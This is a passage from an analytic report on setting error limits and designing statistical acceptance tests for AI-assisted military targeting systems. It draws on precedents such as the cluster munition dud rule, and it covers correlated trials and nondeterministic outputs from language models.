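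The surveillance system described earlier examined 10,000 objects, of which 100 were targets, and produced 5 misses and 198 false alarms. If raising its cutoff lowered recall from 95% to 80% and the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2%, it would produce 20 misses and about 20 false alarms. The change would avoid 178 false alarms but add 15 misses, so it is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 12 times as harmful as a false alarm. The lower cutoff is probably better where an alert only prompts an analyst to take a second look, because a false alarm then takes a minute to check, while a miss may lead to the loss of a convoy. Where an alert leads straight to a strike, the higher cutoff is better, though it may still be too low.

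The user can set a threshold with the same arithmetic. Without the system, the force misses all 100 targets. With the higher cutoff, it finds 80 of them but also gets 20 false alarms, so the system is worth having only if a false alarm is less than about four times as bad as a miss. If the user decides that a false alarm is as bad as ten misses, the false-alarm rate at 80% recall has to be below about 0.08%, or 8 in 10,000 non-targets.

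For a single object, let $q$ be the probability that it is a target, $C_M$ the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. An alert is worth giving when

$$q > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If wrongly striking a civilian vehicle is 99 times as bad as missing an enemy one, the system should recommend a strike only when the vehicle is at least 99% likely to be an enemy's. That rule is safe only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and neural networks are often overconfident.

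This approach prevents a supplier from meeting a limit on one error by making more of the other, but it requires a ratio that states how much worse one error is than the other. For a ship's missile defense, both losses are at least familiar, since a false alarm wastes an interceptor and a miss may lose the ship. For strikes near civilians, the ratio weighs the lives of bystanders against the lives of troops whom a missed enemy might kill. Few officials will want to sign a document that states that ratio, and the law of armed conflict limits which trade-offs they can make. But any cutoff implies a ratio, even if nobody writes it down.

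### Engineering rigor in place of a number

The last method is to require careful engineering and a reasoned case that the system is safe enough, instead of a failure rate. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version for the Department of Defense. Its contributors work at the Pentagon's AI office, the nonprofit research organization MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. A program would have to support the claim that its system, within a defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks". The evidence could include test reports, records of where the training data came from, and security reviews. After fielding the system, the program would have to keep checking that the claim still holds.

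The case for this is that a test score reflects only the conditions tested. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a robot that meets its mechanical reliability targets but makes an unsafe maneuver when someone feeds its sensors malicious input. A safety board that checks only the reliability figures would pass it, and so might a security team that looks only for familiar software flaws. Reviewers are more likely to find the problem if the argument has to cover the whole system.

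The framework lets the developer choose how to assess risk, but it defines risk as a combination of how severe a mishap is and how probable it is. Judging a risk "unacceptable" therefore requires at least a rough idea of its probability, so the framework only postpones the choice of a number. In practice the two approaches can be combined. "The recognizer mislabels no more than 1 in 1,000 civilian trucks" could be one claim in an assurance case, alongside others that no test score could support.

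Under the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012, engineers use a table to rate each hardware hazard by severity and probability. The least likely category short of eliminating the hazard, "improbable", generally means less than one in a million over the life of an item. The resulting risk level determines how senior an official has to be to accept the risk, but the table sets no pass mark. A hazard that could kill someone still counts as a medium risk even when it is improbable.

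The standard treats software differently, on the grounds that engineers can't estimate its probability of failure as they would for hardware. Instead, they combine the severity of the possible mishap with how much control the software has. If the software can cause a death before anyone has time to intervene, the development program has to analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. An outside reviewer can check whether the program did this work, but can't determine the resulting failure rate.

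That compromise suits neural networks less well than ordinary software. Engineers can read ordinary code and find the line that would release a weapon at the wrong time. A trained network's behavior depends on millions or billions of parameters, and reading them won't reveal that it mislabels trucks in snow. Rigor for a learned model therefore has to mean examining its data and behavior, which again requires statistics.

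### Limits too strict to test directly

Some military limits include a number, although nobody could verify it by counting failures. A flight termination system destroys a rocket or missile that has gone off course. In its standard for these systems, the Range Commanders Council, which represents the US test ranges, set a reliability goal of 99.9% at 95% confidence. The goal is meant to protect the public, since a system that fails when needed may let a rocket come down on a town. Demonstrating this reliability by testing complete systems would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is hardly practical because each successful trial destroys the system.

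The ranges rely instead on redundancy, component tests and analysis. Suppose a termination system has two separate sets of components, each 97% reliable, and either can destroy the rocket. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.03², or 9 in 10,000, which meets the goal. Testers can establish 97% reliability with about 100 failure-free trials.

Nuclear weapons have far stricter limits. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation caused by a fault in the weapon. It had to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million for each accident, such as a fire or an aircraft crash. The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons then, so the limit for normal conditions allowed roughly a 3 in 100,000 chance of such a detonation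 across the stockpile. No test program could put a million bombs through accidents, so designers placed several barriers between a stray signal and the detonators, tested each barrier and argued from physics that they would not fail together. Two independent barriers that each fail in 1 accident in 1,000 would both fail in 1 in a million.

Combining safeguards reduces errors most when they fail independently. If two recognizers each miss 1 civilian truck in 1,000 but were trained on similar pictures, they will both miss the same truck more often than 1 time in a million, because they may both miss the same unusual trucks. A mechanical lock, or a rule that blocks weapon release outside an assigned area, is more useful as a second barrier because it fails for different reasons. A program that wants a limit of one in a million for an AI weapon will probably have to rely mostly on such barriers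 to reach it, and set a less strict requirement for the model.

### The 1% rule for cluster munitions

The closest precedent for a public error threshold on a weapon is the US limit on unexploded submunitions, the smaller bombs that a cluster munition scatters by the dozens or hundreds when it opens in the air. Submunitions that fail to explode can kill civilians decades later. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, Defense Secretary William Cohen set the limit at 1% in 2001 for submunitions produced from 2005 on. In June 2008 a successor, Robert Gates, extended it to use in war. Through 2018, a combatant commander, who runs US operations in a region, had to approve any use of cluster munitions with a higher failure rate. After that, the policy allowed US forces to use only those that left less than 1% of their submunitions unexploded, with no waivers.

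*Cluster Munitions* (2019), the Congressional Research Service's history of the policy, gives no calculation linking 1% to a tolerable number of casualties. The timing suggests a political basis, since Gates signed the policy less than three weeks after other countries agreed on a treaty banning most cluster munitions. US officials had said they preferred technical fixes to a ban.

Official documents differed on what the 1% covered. The Department of Defense's announcement, *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008), described the rule as requiring 99% of bomblets to explode on contact. The policy itself limited unexploded submunitions "after arming", which seems to leave out duds that never armed. A bomblet that armed, failed to explode on impact and destroyed itself a minute later would count as a failure under the announcement but not under the policy. The policy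 also applied the limit "across the range of intended operational environments". Congress used the same wording in a 2009 export law, and *Guidance on the Sale of Cluster Munitions*, from the Pentagon's arms-sales agency (DSCA), quotes that law.

Testers could check a 1% rate on a range fairly easily, because a few hundred submunitions without a dud would be enough and a single weapon may contain that many. The problem was performance in the field, where soft ground, trees, temperature, age and the method of delivery all affect the rate. The Congressional Research Service cites manufacturers' claims of 2% to 5% duds and mine-clearance specialists' reports of 10% to 30%. It also questioned whether munitions could reach 1% outside a laboratory, even with devices to deactivate the duds. Each military service was to verify its own rate, including after use in combat, according to *Q&A on New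 DoD Cluster Munitions Policy*, a leaked State Department cable published by Scoop.

The rule had some effect. The Army decided in December 2008 to stop buying a rocket warhead whose submunitions had a dud rate of up to 5%, and the Air Force acquired weapons that met the limit. But most of the stockpile did not change in time. Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan removed the deadline on November 30, 2017, 13 months before it would have taken effect. Commanders could keep using munitions with dud rates above 1%, with no date for replacing them. Shanahan cited changes in the security environment and years of underinvestment in replacements. New purchases still had to meet the 1% limit or have "advanced features" to reduce the danger from duds.

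In Inside Defense's *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions*, a Pentagon spokesman defended the decision by saying that giving up the existing stocks would have risked "much greater military and civilian casualties in a conflict". The department had in effect replaced an absolute limit with a comparison against fighting without the weapon. That may have been right, but outsiders would need casualty estimates for both cases to check it. The export limit survived because it was in a statute, which a deputy secretary could not revoke, and Congress still included it in the spending law for 2019.

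Even a 1% dud rate can leave many unexploded submunitions in practice. In the first three weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US and British forces used cluster munitions containing an estimated 1.8 to 2 million submunitions. A 1% dud rate would have left 18,000 to 20,000 duds. The rates of 10% to 30% that clearance specialists reported would have left 180,000 to 600,000.

### Error counts at the tempo of the Iran war

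The same conversion from a rate to a count is useful for AI-assisted targeting if the number of targets is known. The usual figure for the 2026 Iran campaign is 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) reported it on March 1, the day after the strikes began, from fact sheets and other statements by US military units. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated it the next day, according to the Department of War transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. Both sources count targets that US forces struck, not targets that an AI recommended. Caine also said the operation was the culmination of months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets, so software probably did not produce the list in a day.

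Later accounts gave AI a larger role. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote, citing a newspaper report, that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, had used Anthropic's language model Claude to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets. Planners could use Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and planning software. However, Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*, the Pentagon said in a sworn statement that a different model, Grok, played a role in strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The figure of 1,000 is therefore reliable as a count of targets struck, but not of targets recommended by AI.

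For the longer campaign, CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 13,000 targets struck by April 6. Stanley used the same total for 38 days, an average of about 340 targets a day. The table applies hypothetical error rates to these totals, as if each target had depended on one AI-supported decision. The last column assumes errors are independent.

| Wrongful strikes per target | Expected in 1,000 targets | Expected in 13,000 targets | Chance of at least one in 13,000 |
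|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 130 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 13 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 73% |
| 1 in 253,000 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 5% |

These figures are hypothetical because the actual error rate in Iran is not public. They show that even a low error rate can produce many wrongful strikes in a large campaign. A process that is right 99% of the time would hit ten wrong targets on the first day. At the limit of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is 5% over 500 engagements and 73% over the campaign's 13,000. Keeping the chance at 5% over the whole campaign would require a limit about 25 times stricter.

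These counts also treat all errors as equal, although the school in Minab was only one of 13,000 targets. Each severity class therefore needs its own limit. The school strike reportedly resulted from outdated intelligence, so a limit on the model's errors alone would not have covered it.

Tempo also affects how many errors people catch. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If checking each one properly took 20 minutes and all the checks had to happen that day, about 14 people would have to be working at any given time. Much of the checking for the first day could have been done during the months of planning, but targets that turn up during a war can't be checked that far ahead. Former officials suggest that this is already a problem. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), they describe AI-supported systems that largely worked as programmed and people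 who may be unable to keep up. Defense One likewise blames the school strike on targeting that moved faster than people could validate it, though the outdated record was years old and a slower review might have missed it too.

Neither account includes a measured catch rate. But if a commander speeds up targeting without adding reviewers, and operators who caught 90% of errors now catch half, a model that errs once in 1,000 engagements will cause five times as many wrongful strikes while still meeting its requirement.

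## How many trials an acceptance test needs

Once the user has chosen a threshold, the tester has to decide how many trials to run to determine whether the system meets it. With too few trials, a bad system can pass by luck. But a plan designed only to prevent that mistake may reject most good systems.

### The zero-failure rule

The simplest acceptance test passes a system only if it gets through every trial without a failure. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the threshold $p$ succeeds in one trial with probability $1-p$, and in $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a confidence level $C$, the tester needs that probability to be at most $1-C$, so

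$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C, \quad\text{which gives}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The tester rounds $n$ up to a whole number. A system worse than the threshold is even less likely to pass, so the consumer's risk is at most $1-C$.

| Threshold | Trials at 80% confidence | At 90% | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 161 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

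At 95% confidence, the number of trials needed is close to 3 divided by the threshold. Making the threshold ten times stricter therefore takes about ten times as many trials, and a threshold of 1 in 10,000 needs almost 30,000, more than most field tests could run. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more trials.

The formula applies equally to a neural network and an artillery fuze, provided the trials are independent. Video frames of one truck are not independent, so 299 of them count as far fewer than 299 trials.

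The zero-failure rule protects the troops, but it can reject a supplier's system that meets the requirement. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a system's true failure rate is 0.5%. Its chance of completing 299 trials without a failure is $0.995^{299}$, or 22%, so the test would reject it 78% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate of about 0.035%, or 1 in 2,800. A user who sets a 1% requirement and tests it this way is in effect asking suppliers for a failure rate 28 times lower, and can expect to pay more for it.

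### Allowing some failures

A fairer plan allows a few failures and runs more trials to compensate. If the pass mark is $c$ failures or fewer in $n$ trials, a system with failure rate $p$ passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The tester chooses $c$ and then increases $n$ until a system at the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing. The table gives the results for a 1% threshold.

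| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | At 0.5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% | 5% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% | 5% |
| 17 | About 2,550 | Nearly 100% | 90% | 5% |

All five plans protect the user equally well against a system that only just misses the requirement, but they differ in how often they pass good systems. The 773-trial plan still rejects the 0.5% system more than half the time, and giving that system a 90% chance of passing takes about 2,550 trials. Even the 473-trial plan, however, would pass a 0.1% system 92% of the time. A short test is therefore likely to pass a system only if its error rate is far below the threshold.

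An operating characteristic curve plots the probability of passing against the true failure rate, and each row of the table gives three points on one such curve. The height of the curve at the threshold is the consumer's risk. The producer's risk is the gap between the curve and 100% at a lower failure rate that the user considers good enough. A perfect test's curve would drop straight from 100% to zero at the threshold, and adding trials makes a real test's curve drop more steeply.

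A tester needs two failure rates, one unacceptable and one good enough, and tolerable risks of accepting a system with the first and of rejecting a system with the second. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* (STAT T&E COE, 2013), from the Pentagon's center for test statistics, works through a case where a 10% failure rate is good enough, 20% is unacceptable, and both risks are 10%. The test takes 86 trials, and the system passes with up to 12 failures. Rates of 0.5% and 1% are also a factor of two apart, but the same risks would take roughly 1,900 trials because the information comes mostly from failures, which are rarer. In Britain's defense reliability manual, SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration* has the parties agree on both risks when they plan the test.

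Making a test plan fairer can also make it easier for a weaker design to pass, as a change to the US Army's helmet tests shows. The National Research Council's *Review of Department of Defense Test Protocols for Combat Helmets* (2014) compared the operating characteristic curves of two plans. The Army's original plan fired 20 shots at four helmets and allowed no penetrations, while DOT&E's plan allowed up to 17 penetrations in 240 shots. A design with a 10% penetration rate would pass roughly one time in ten under either plan. But a design with a 5% rate would pass 36% of the time under the Army's plan and about 94% of the time under DOT&E's.

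The longer test distinguishes a 5% penetration rate from a 10% rate much more reliably, but it also weakens the manufacturer's incentive to do better than the threshold. For a 90% chance of passing, a manufacturer had to get its penetration rate down to about 0.5% under the old plan but only to about 5.5% under the new one. Helmets at the time did far better than either, with 7 penetrations in about 12,000 shots. Still, a lenient threshold may have been harmless only because a short, harsh test made suppliers aim well below it. A program that replaces such a test with a longer one should check whether the threshold itself is strict enough.

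### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

A fixed plan runs to the end even if the answer is obvious early. Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on weapons problems for the US military during the Second World War, developed a test that checks the evidence after every trial. Let $p_0$ be the failure rate that is good enough, $p_1$ the unacceptable rate, $\alpha$ the producer's risk and $\beta$ the consumer's risk. After $n$ trials with $k$ failures, the tester calculates how much better the unacceptable rate explains the results than the good one does:

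$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}.$$

The system passes when $\Lambda$ falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$ and fails when $\Lambda$ rises to $(1-\beta)/\alpha$. Between those limits, the test continues.

With $p_0$ at 0.5%, $p_1$ at 1%, a producer's risk of 10% and a consumer's risk of 5%, the limits on $\Lambda$ are 0.056 and 9.5. Each failure doubles $\Lambda$ and each success lowers it by about 0.5%. A system with no failures passes after 574 trials, and each failure adds about 139 more. Four failures in the first 107 trials are enough to reject the system.

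Wald's approximations give an average sequential test length of about 1,540 trials for a system with a true rate of 0.5% and about 1,030 for one with a true rate of 1%. These are about 40% and 60% fewer than the roughly 2,550 trials in the fixed plan with the same risks. Roltsch (2025), in *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing*, reports the same range of reductions for sequential and Bayesian tests of how long IT systems run between failures. These reductions are averages. If a system's true rate is near 0.7%, the evidence stays ambiguous for a long time, and a single test can run past 2,550 trials. Planners therefore usually set a maximum number of trials and accept a small change in the risks.

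Defense testers have seldom used the method. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) found it uncommon in operational tests and suggested that its technical demands were one reason. It was also hard to use in practice because test directors have to book soldiers and ranges for fixed dates, and someone has to analyze results quickly enough to decide whether to continue. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) added that scoring conferences may wait to score a failure until engineers fully understand its cause.

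Most of these obstacles disappear when testers run a recognizer on recorded images with known contents, because software can score each answer immediately. Testers must then run the images in random order, because if all the daytime scenes came first, a system that fails at night could pass before it reached a night scene.

### Counting evidence from earlier tests

A Bayesian plan, unlike the plans so far, uses what was already known about the system before the test. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate based on earlier evidence or judgment, and updates it with each trial. The system passes if the updated distribution gives, say, a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the threshold.

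The usual prior for pass-or-fail trials is a beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(a,b)$. After $k$ failures in $n$ trials, it becomes $\text{Beta}(a+k,\ b+n-k)$, so updating only requires adding the failures to $a$ and the successes to $b$. Setting $a=b=1$ treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start. With that prior, a 1% threshold requires 298 trials without a failure, almost the same number as under the zero-failure rule.

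The reduction in trials comes from an informative prior. If the system has completed 200 developmental trials without a failure and testers count them in full, it needs only 98 more. If the prior is sound, the Bayesian result also lets testers say that there is a 95% probability that the system meets the threshold. Officials often wrongly interpret a confidence level this way.

Suppose the 200 developmental trials used easy scenes and provide no evidence about performance in the field. A system that fails 1% of the time there has a 37% chance of passing the remaining 98 trials without a failure, compared with 5% for the full 299-trial test. For a system that fails 2% of the time, the chance is 14% instead of 0.2%. Whichever system passed, the test report would give a 95% probability that its failure rate is below 1%. With a strong enough prior, equivalent to 298 imaginary successes, a system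 would pass before its first trial.

Estimates from developmental testing are often optimistic. A 2015 National Research Council study called this well known and presented a comparison of developmental and operational reliability for 44 major Army systems tested between 1995 and 2004. It attributed the gap to highly trained operators, scripted events, the absence of enemy countermeasures and the use of simulation for some functions. For AI, another likely cause is that a contractor's test images often come from the same collection as the training images.

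Testers can discount the earlier data instead of discarding them. If each developmental trial counts as half a trial, the system in the example needs 198 new trials instead of 98. The discount should be steeper if the supplier has retrained the model since the earlier trials. Because the discount is a judgment, the 2015 study recommended that testers document how they produced the prior, justify using it and show how much the result depends on it. They should probably also calculate how often the plan would pass a system at the threshold if the prior were irrelevant, as in the 37% figure above. A decision-maker can understand that number without knowing Bayesian statistics.

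Pentagon testers have been interested in Bayesian methods for years. DOT&E's older *Reliability Test Planning Guidance 3.0* offered Bayesian planning as an alternative to ordinary operating characteristic curves, one that could shorten tests while controlling the risks. Freeman and Kerr's *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (2023) describes Bayesian methods developed for DOT&E to combine results from contractor, developmental, live-fire and operational tests with those from simulations.

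In *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, Freeman and Wach (2023) propose that testers of AI would need fewer samples if the government could examine the model, and fewer still if it also had the training data and algorithms. This is plausible, since a tester who knows the training data contain no snow can focus trials on snowy conditions. But it was a hypothesis, and they presented their work, including pilot scenarios with soccer players and road traffic, as groundwork for a later study on a realistic system.

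The table compares the methods for a 1% error threshold and a consumer's risk of 5%. The plans in the second and third rows also give a system with a 0.5% error rate a 90% chance of passing.

| Plan | Trials | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures allowed | 299 | Costly trials of a system that is probably far better than the threshold | Rejects most systems that are only twice as good as required |
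| Fixed length, 17 failures allowed | About 2,550 | Cheap trials of a system near the threshold | Continues after the answer is clear |
| Sequential | At most about 1,860 on average | Trials that testers can score at once and run in random order | Unpredictable length |
| Bayesian, with 200 earlier successes | 98 | Relevant earlier data on the same version | Flattering earlier data raise the consumer's risk |

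### Confidence levels when trials are expensive

No statistical principle requires 95% confidence. Roltsch writes that testers often set the consumer's risk at 20%, or 80% confidence, to limit the cost of the test, and then set the producer's risk at about 20% to match. For a 1% threshold with no failures allowed, this reduces the test from 299 trials to 161. If every trial destroyed a $1 million missile, the smaller test would save $138 million. But a system right at the threshold would pass one time in five instead of one in twenty.

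The 1998 study recommended weighing that trade directly. A program should keep adding trials as long as each one costs no more than the loss it can be expected to prevent. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a system fails 2% of the time, and that fielding such a system would cost $1 billion in repairs and lost missions. A bad system has a 13% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure, so the expected loss is about $27 million. After 150 trials it is about $10 million, and after 200 about $4 million. At $200,000 a trial, 50 more trials cost $10 million. The step from 100 to 150 trials saves about $17 million and is worth taking, but the step from 150 to 200 saves only about $6 million. (The calculation leaves out the cost of rejecting a good system, which favors a shorter zero-failure test.)

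The method is hard to apply when the losses include lives. The National Research Council acknowledged that someone would have to compare a soldier's life with test dollars, and that increasing one system's test budget means cutting another's. It still preferred an explicit judgment to alternatives such as giving testing a fixed percentage of a program's budget. A fixed percentage doesn't depend on how uncertain the system's performance is or how serious a mistake would be.

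The usual argument for 80% confidence, that trials are expensive, is weak for many AI tests. Running a recognizer on another thousand recorded images costs very little and uses up no missiles. The expensive parts are collecting new, independent scenes and establishing what was in them, or putting real crews in front of the display. A program that already has enough labeled scenes has little reason to accept a 20% chance of passing a system whose true error rate is at the threshold.

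The confidence level can also vary with the severity of the error. A program might require 95% confidence for labels that could lead to a strike on civilians and 80% for errors that only waste an analyst's time. But each additional limit gives a good system another chance to fail. If a test sets three limits, each with a producer's risk of 10%, and the results are independent, a good system will fail at least one 27% of the time.

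### A long record of small tests

The budget has often determined the sample size. The National Research Council's 1998 study describes the test plan for the Longbow Apache helicopter as typical of the best work at the time. Testers wanted a 90% chance of detecting a ten-point improvement in the probability of a hit over the older Apache, and no more than a 10% chance of reporting an improvement when there was none. That required about 325 firing opportunities for each helicopter, and the test used roughly that many. More often, on large programs, the calculated test cost more than the program manager had budgeted. The manager then negotiated with the testers and DOT&E, and the test usually became much smaller.

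The study also illustrated how far a system must exceed its requirement to be likely to pass a small test. Suppose a system has to show 81% reliability at only 80% confidence. With eight trials, it must succeed in all of them, and it needs a true reliability of about 97% to have a 79% chance of doing so. With 400 trials, a true reliability of about 84% is enough for about the same chance of passing.

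The National Research Council therefore concluded that, within a reasonable test budget, standard confidence measures alone often could not support DOT&E's legally required finding that a complex system was effective and suitable. For programs that could not afford the ideal sample, it recommended designing the test to learn as much as possible for the money, using relevant data from other tests, and attaching a statement of uncertainty to every estimate. Seventeen years later, the 2015 study still found that limited budgets often made operational tests too short to estimate reliability precisely.

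Inadequate tests still appear to be common, although the latest public figures do not show how many were too small. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4, similar to the previous nine years. Reasons for the lower ratings included too little data for rigorous analysis, unrealistic conditions and test articles that differed from the fielded system. In 10 of the year's 28 system reports, DOT&E had too little data from early fielding or early operational tests to make a full assessment.

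Official guidance on sample size has become less specific. IDA, a research center that works for the Pentagon, noted in 2016 that the test-planning guidebook of the time emphasized operating characteristic curves for operational tests. The Department of Defense canceled a later version of that guidebook in December 2024, when it issued the current manual on test plans. Under the manual, each program assesses its risks to decide how much independent testing it needs and how much data it can take from earlier tests. The factors include the system's complexity, the realism of the test environment and the consequences of failure, but the manual does not specify a consumer's risk for any level of danger.

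DOT&E still supports statistical test design, and it plans to draw more on contractor tests, developmental tests and early use in the field. These sources could give testers many more trials, but using them makes the choice of prior more important.

### False passes from valid plans

A tester who calculates the right number of trials can still raise the risk of passing a bad system by stopping when the results look good. Suppose a program office plans 299 trials with no failures allowed. The system fails once, so the office switches to a plan that allows one failure in 473 trials, then two in 628, then three in 773, and stops at the first plan the system passes. Each plan has a 5% consumer's risk on its own, but a system that fails exactly 1% of the time has about an 11% chance of passing at least one of them. Adding more plans would raise that chance further. Wald's test also allows the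 tester to stop early, but its limits account for the repeated checks.

Retesting until a system passes has a larger effect. If an unacceptable system has a 5% chance of passing one test, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. At 80% confidence, the chance rises from 20% on one test to 49% over three. Retesting is legitimate after a real repair, but a supplier can always make a small change to a model and call it a new version. If the new test reuses the old images, the supplier may have tuned the model to them, so a pass may not carry over to new scenes. Officials can limit these problems by recording every attempt, using fresh trials, and pooling all the results for versions that don't differ materially. The National Research Council likewise insisted that testers report every failure and document the reason for removing any from the data.

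The most common mistake may be to treat the observed error rate as proof that a system meets its limit. A recognizer that makes 2 errors in 300 trials has an observed error rate of 0.67%, which is below a 1% limit, but the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 2.1%. If testers passed every system with an observed rate below 1% in 300 trials, a system with a true rate of 1% would pass 42% of the time and one with a true rate of 1.5% would pass 17% of the time. In 1998 the National Research Council found that evaluations of operational tests mostly compared averages and percentages directly with the requirement, and only sometimes added a simple significance test.

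Reporting a confidence interval helps only if the pass rule uses it well. The National Research Council described two possible rules in 2015. A small test will reject many good systems if the whole interval has to be better than the requirement, and will pass many bad ones if the interval only has to include the requirement.

If a system with a 1% error threshold fails once in 20 trials, its observed failure rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The interval includes 1%, so the system passes under the second rule. A system that fails 10% of the time, ten times the limit, would pass this test 39% of the time. A program office that expected poor results would have a reason to ask for fewer trials.

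The National Research Council preferred to have officials define the lowest acceptable reliability, at which the system would still be worth buying, and compare the confidence bound with that. The requirement could then be set somewhat higher, so that a supplier that met it would probably pass. Officials would have to set both numbers before the test, because afterward they could choose whatever reliability the system had reached as the lowest acceptable level.

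## Repeated runs and correlated trials

The sample sizes calculated so far assume independent trials. A tester who runs short of scenarios may repeat some to reach the required sample size, but a repeat usually provides less information than a new scenario.

### What a repeated run is worth

Suppose two AI agents each fail 10% of their runs over 100 scenarios. Agent A fails every time in the same ten scenarios and never in the other 90. Agent B has a 10% chance of failing each run, whatever the scenario. Rerunning a scenario reveals nothing new about agent A, because the result is always the same. For agent B, a rerun is as informative as a new scenario. Real language models usually fall between the two.

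To measure where a system falls, a tester can split the variance of its results into two parts. Let $r_i$ be the failure rate in scenario $i$ and $r$ the average over all scenarios. Then

$$r(1-r) = \mathrm{Var}(r_i) + \mathrm{E}[r_i(1-r_i)].$$

The left side is the total variance of a single pass-or-fail result. The first term on the right comes from differences between scenarios, and the second comes from chance within each scenario. The first term divided by the total is $\rho$, the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. For agent A, $\rho$ is 1, and for agent B it is 0.

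With $m$ runs of each scenario, the variance of the average failure rate is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as large as it would be with the same number of independent trials. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. For $n$ scenarios,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

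If a tester runs 100 scenarios ten times each and $\rho$ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 182 independent trials. Running each scenario 100 times would raise that number only to 198, and it would stay below 200 however many times each scenario was repeated.

Ignoring the correlation makes a result look more precise than it is. If the system failed 100 of the 1,000 runs, a tester who treated them as independent would report a 95% confidence interval of 8.1% to 11.9%. The correct interval is about 5.6% to 14.4%. Under a 12% limit, the tester would accept the system even though the correct interval extends above the limit.

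The effective sample size describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide for the zero-failure rule. It is safer to count each scenario as one trial, which fails if any of its runs fails. If no run fails across 299 scenarios, the result supports a 1% limit at 95% confidence, however correlated the runs within each scenario are. If no run fails in 300 runs spread over 30 scenarios, the tester may be able to support a limit of only 9.5%.

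Results from different scenarios can also be correlated if the scenarios have something in common. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines a test of math problems, each translated into ten languages. Allowing for the shared problems made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave only about as precise an estimate as 700 independent ones would. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

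Field trials have the same structure, since vehicles filmed on one flight share the weather, the sensor and the crew. Even a weak correlation matters if the groups are large. Suppose a recognizer examines 50 vehicles on each of 20 flights, and results from the same flight have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,000 vehicles then provide about as much information as 169 independent trials.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

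A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favors the most likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature changes these to 69% and 31%. At temperature zero, the software always takes the more likely one.

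Setting the temperature to zero should make a model's output repeatable, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens have almost the same score, that difference can change which one the model selects, and every later token depends on that choice.

In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified varying server load as the main reason the same question can get different answers. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it carries out the calculations, so an answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that this is not limited to graphics processors. In the company's experiment, 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different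 outputs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). After engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all the outputs matched.

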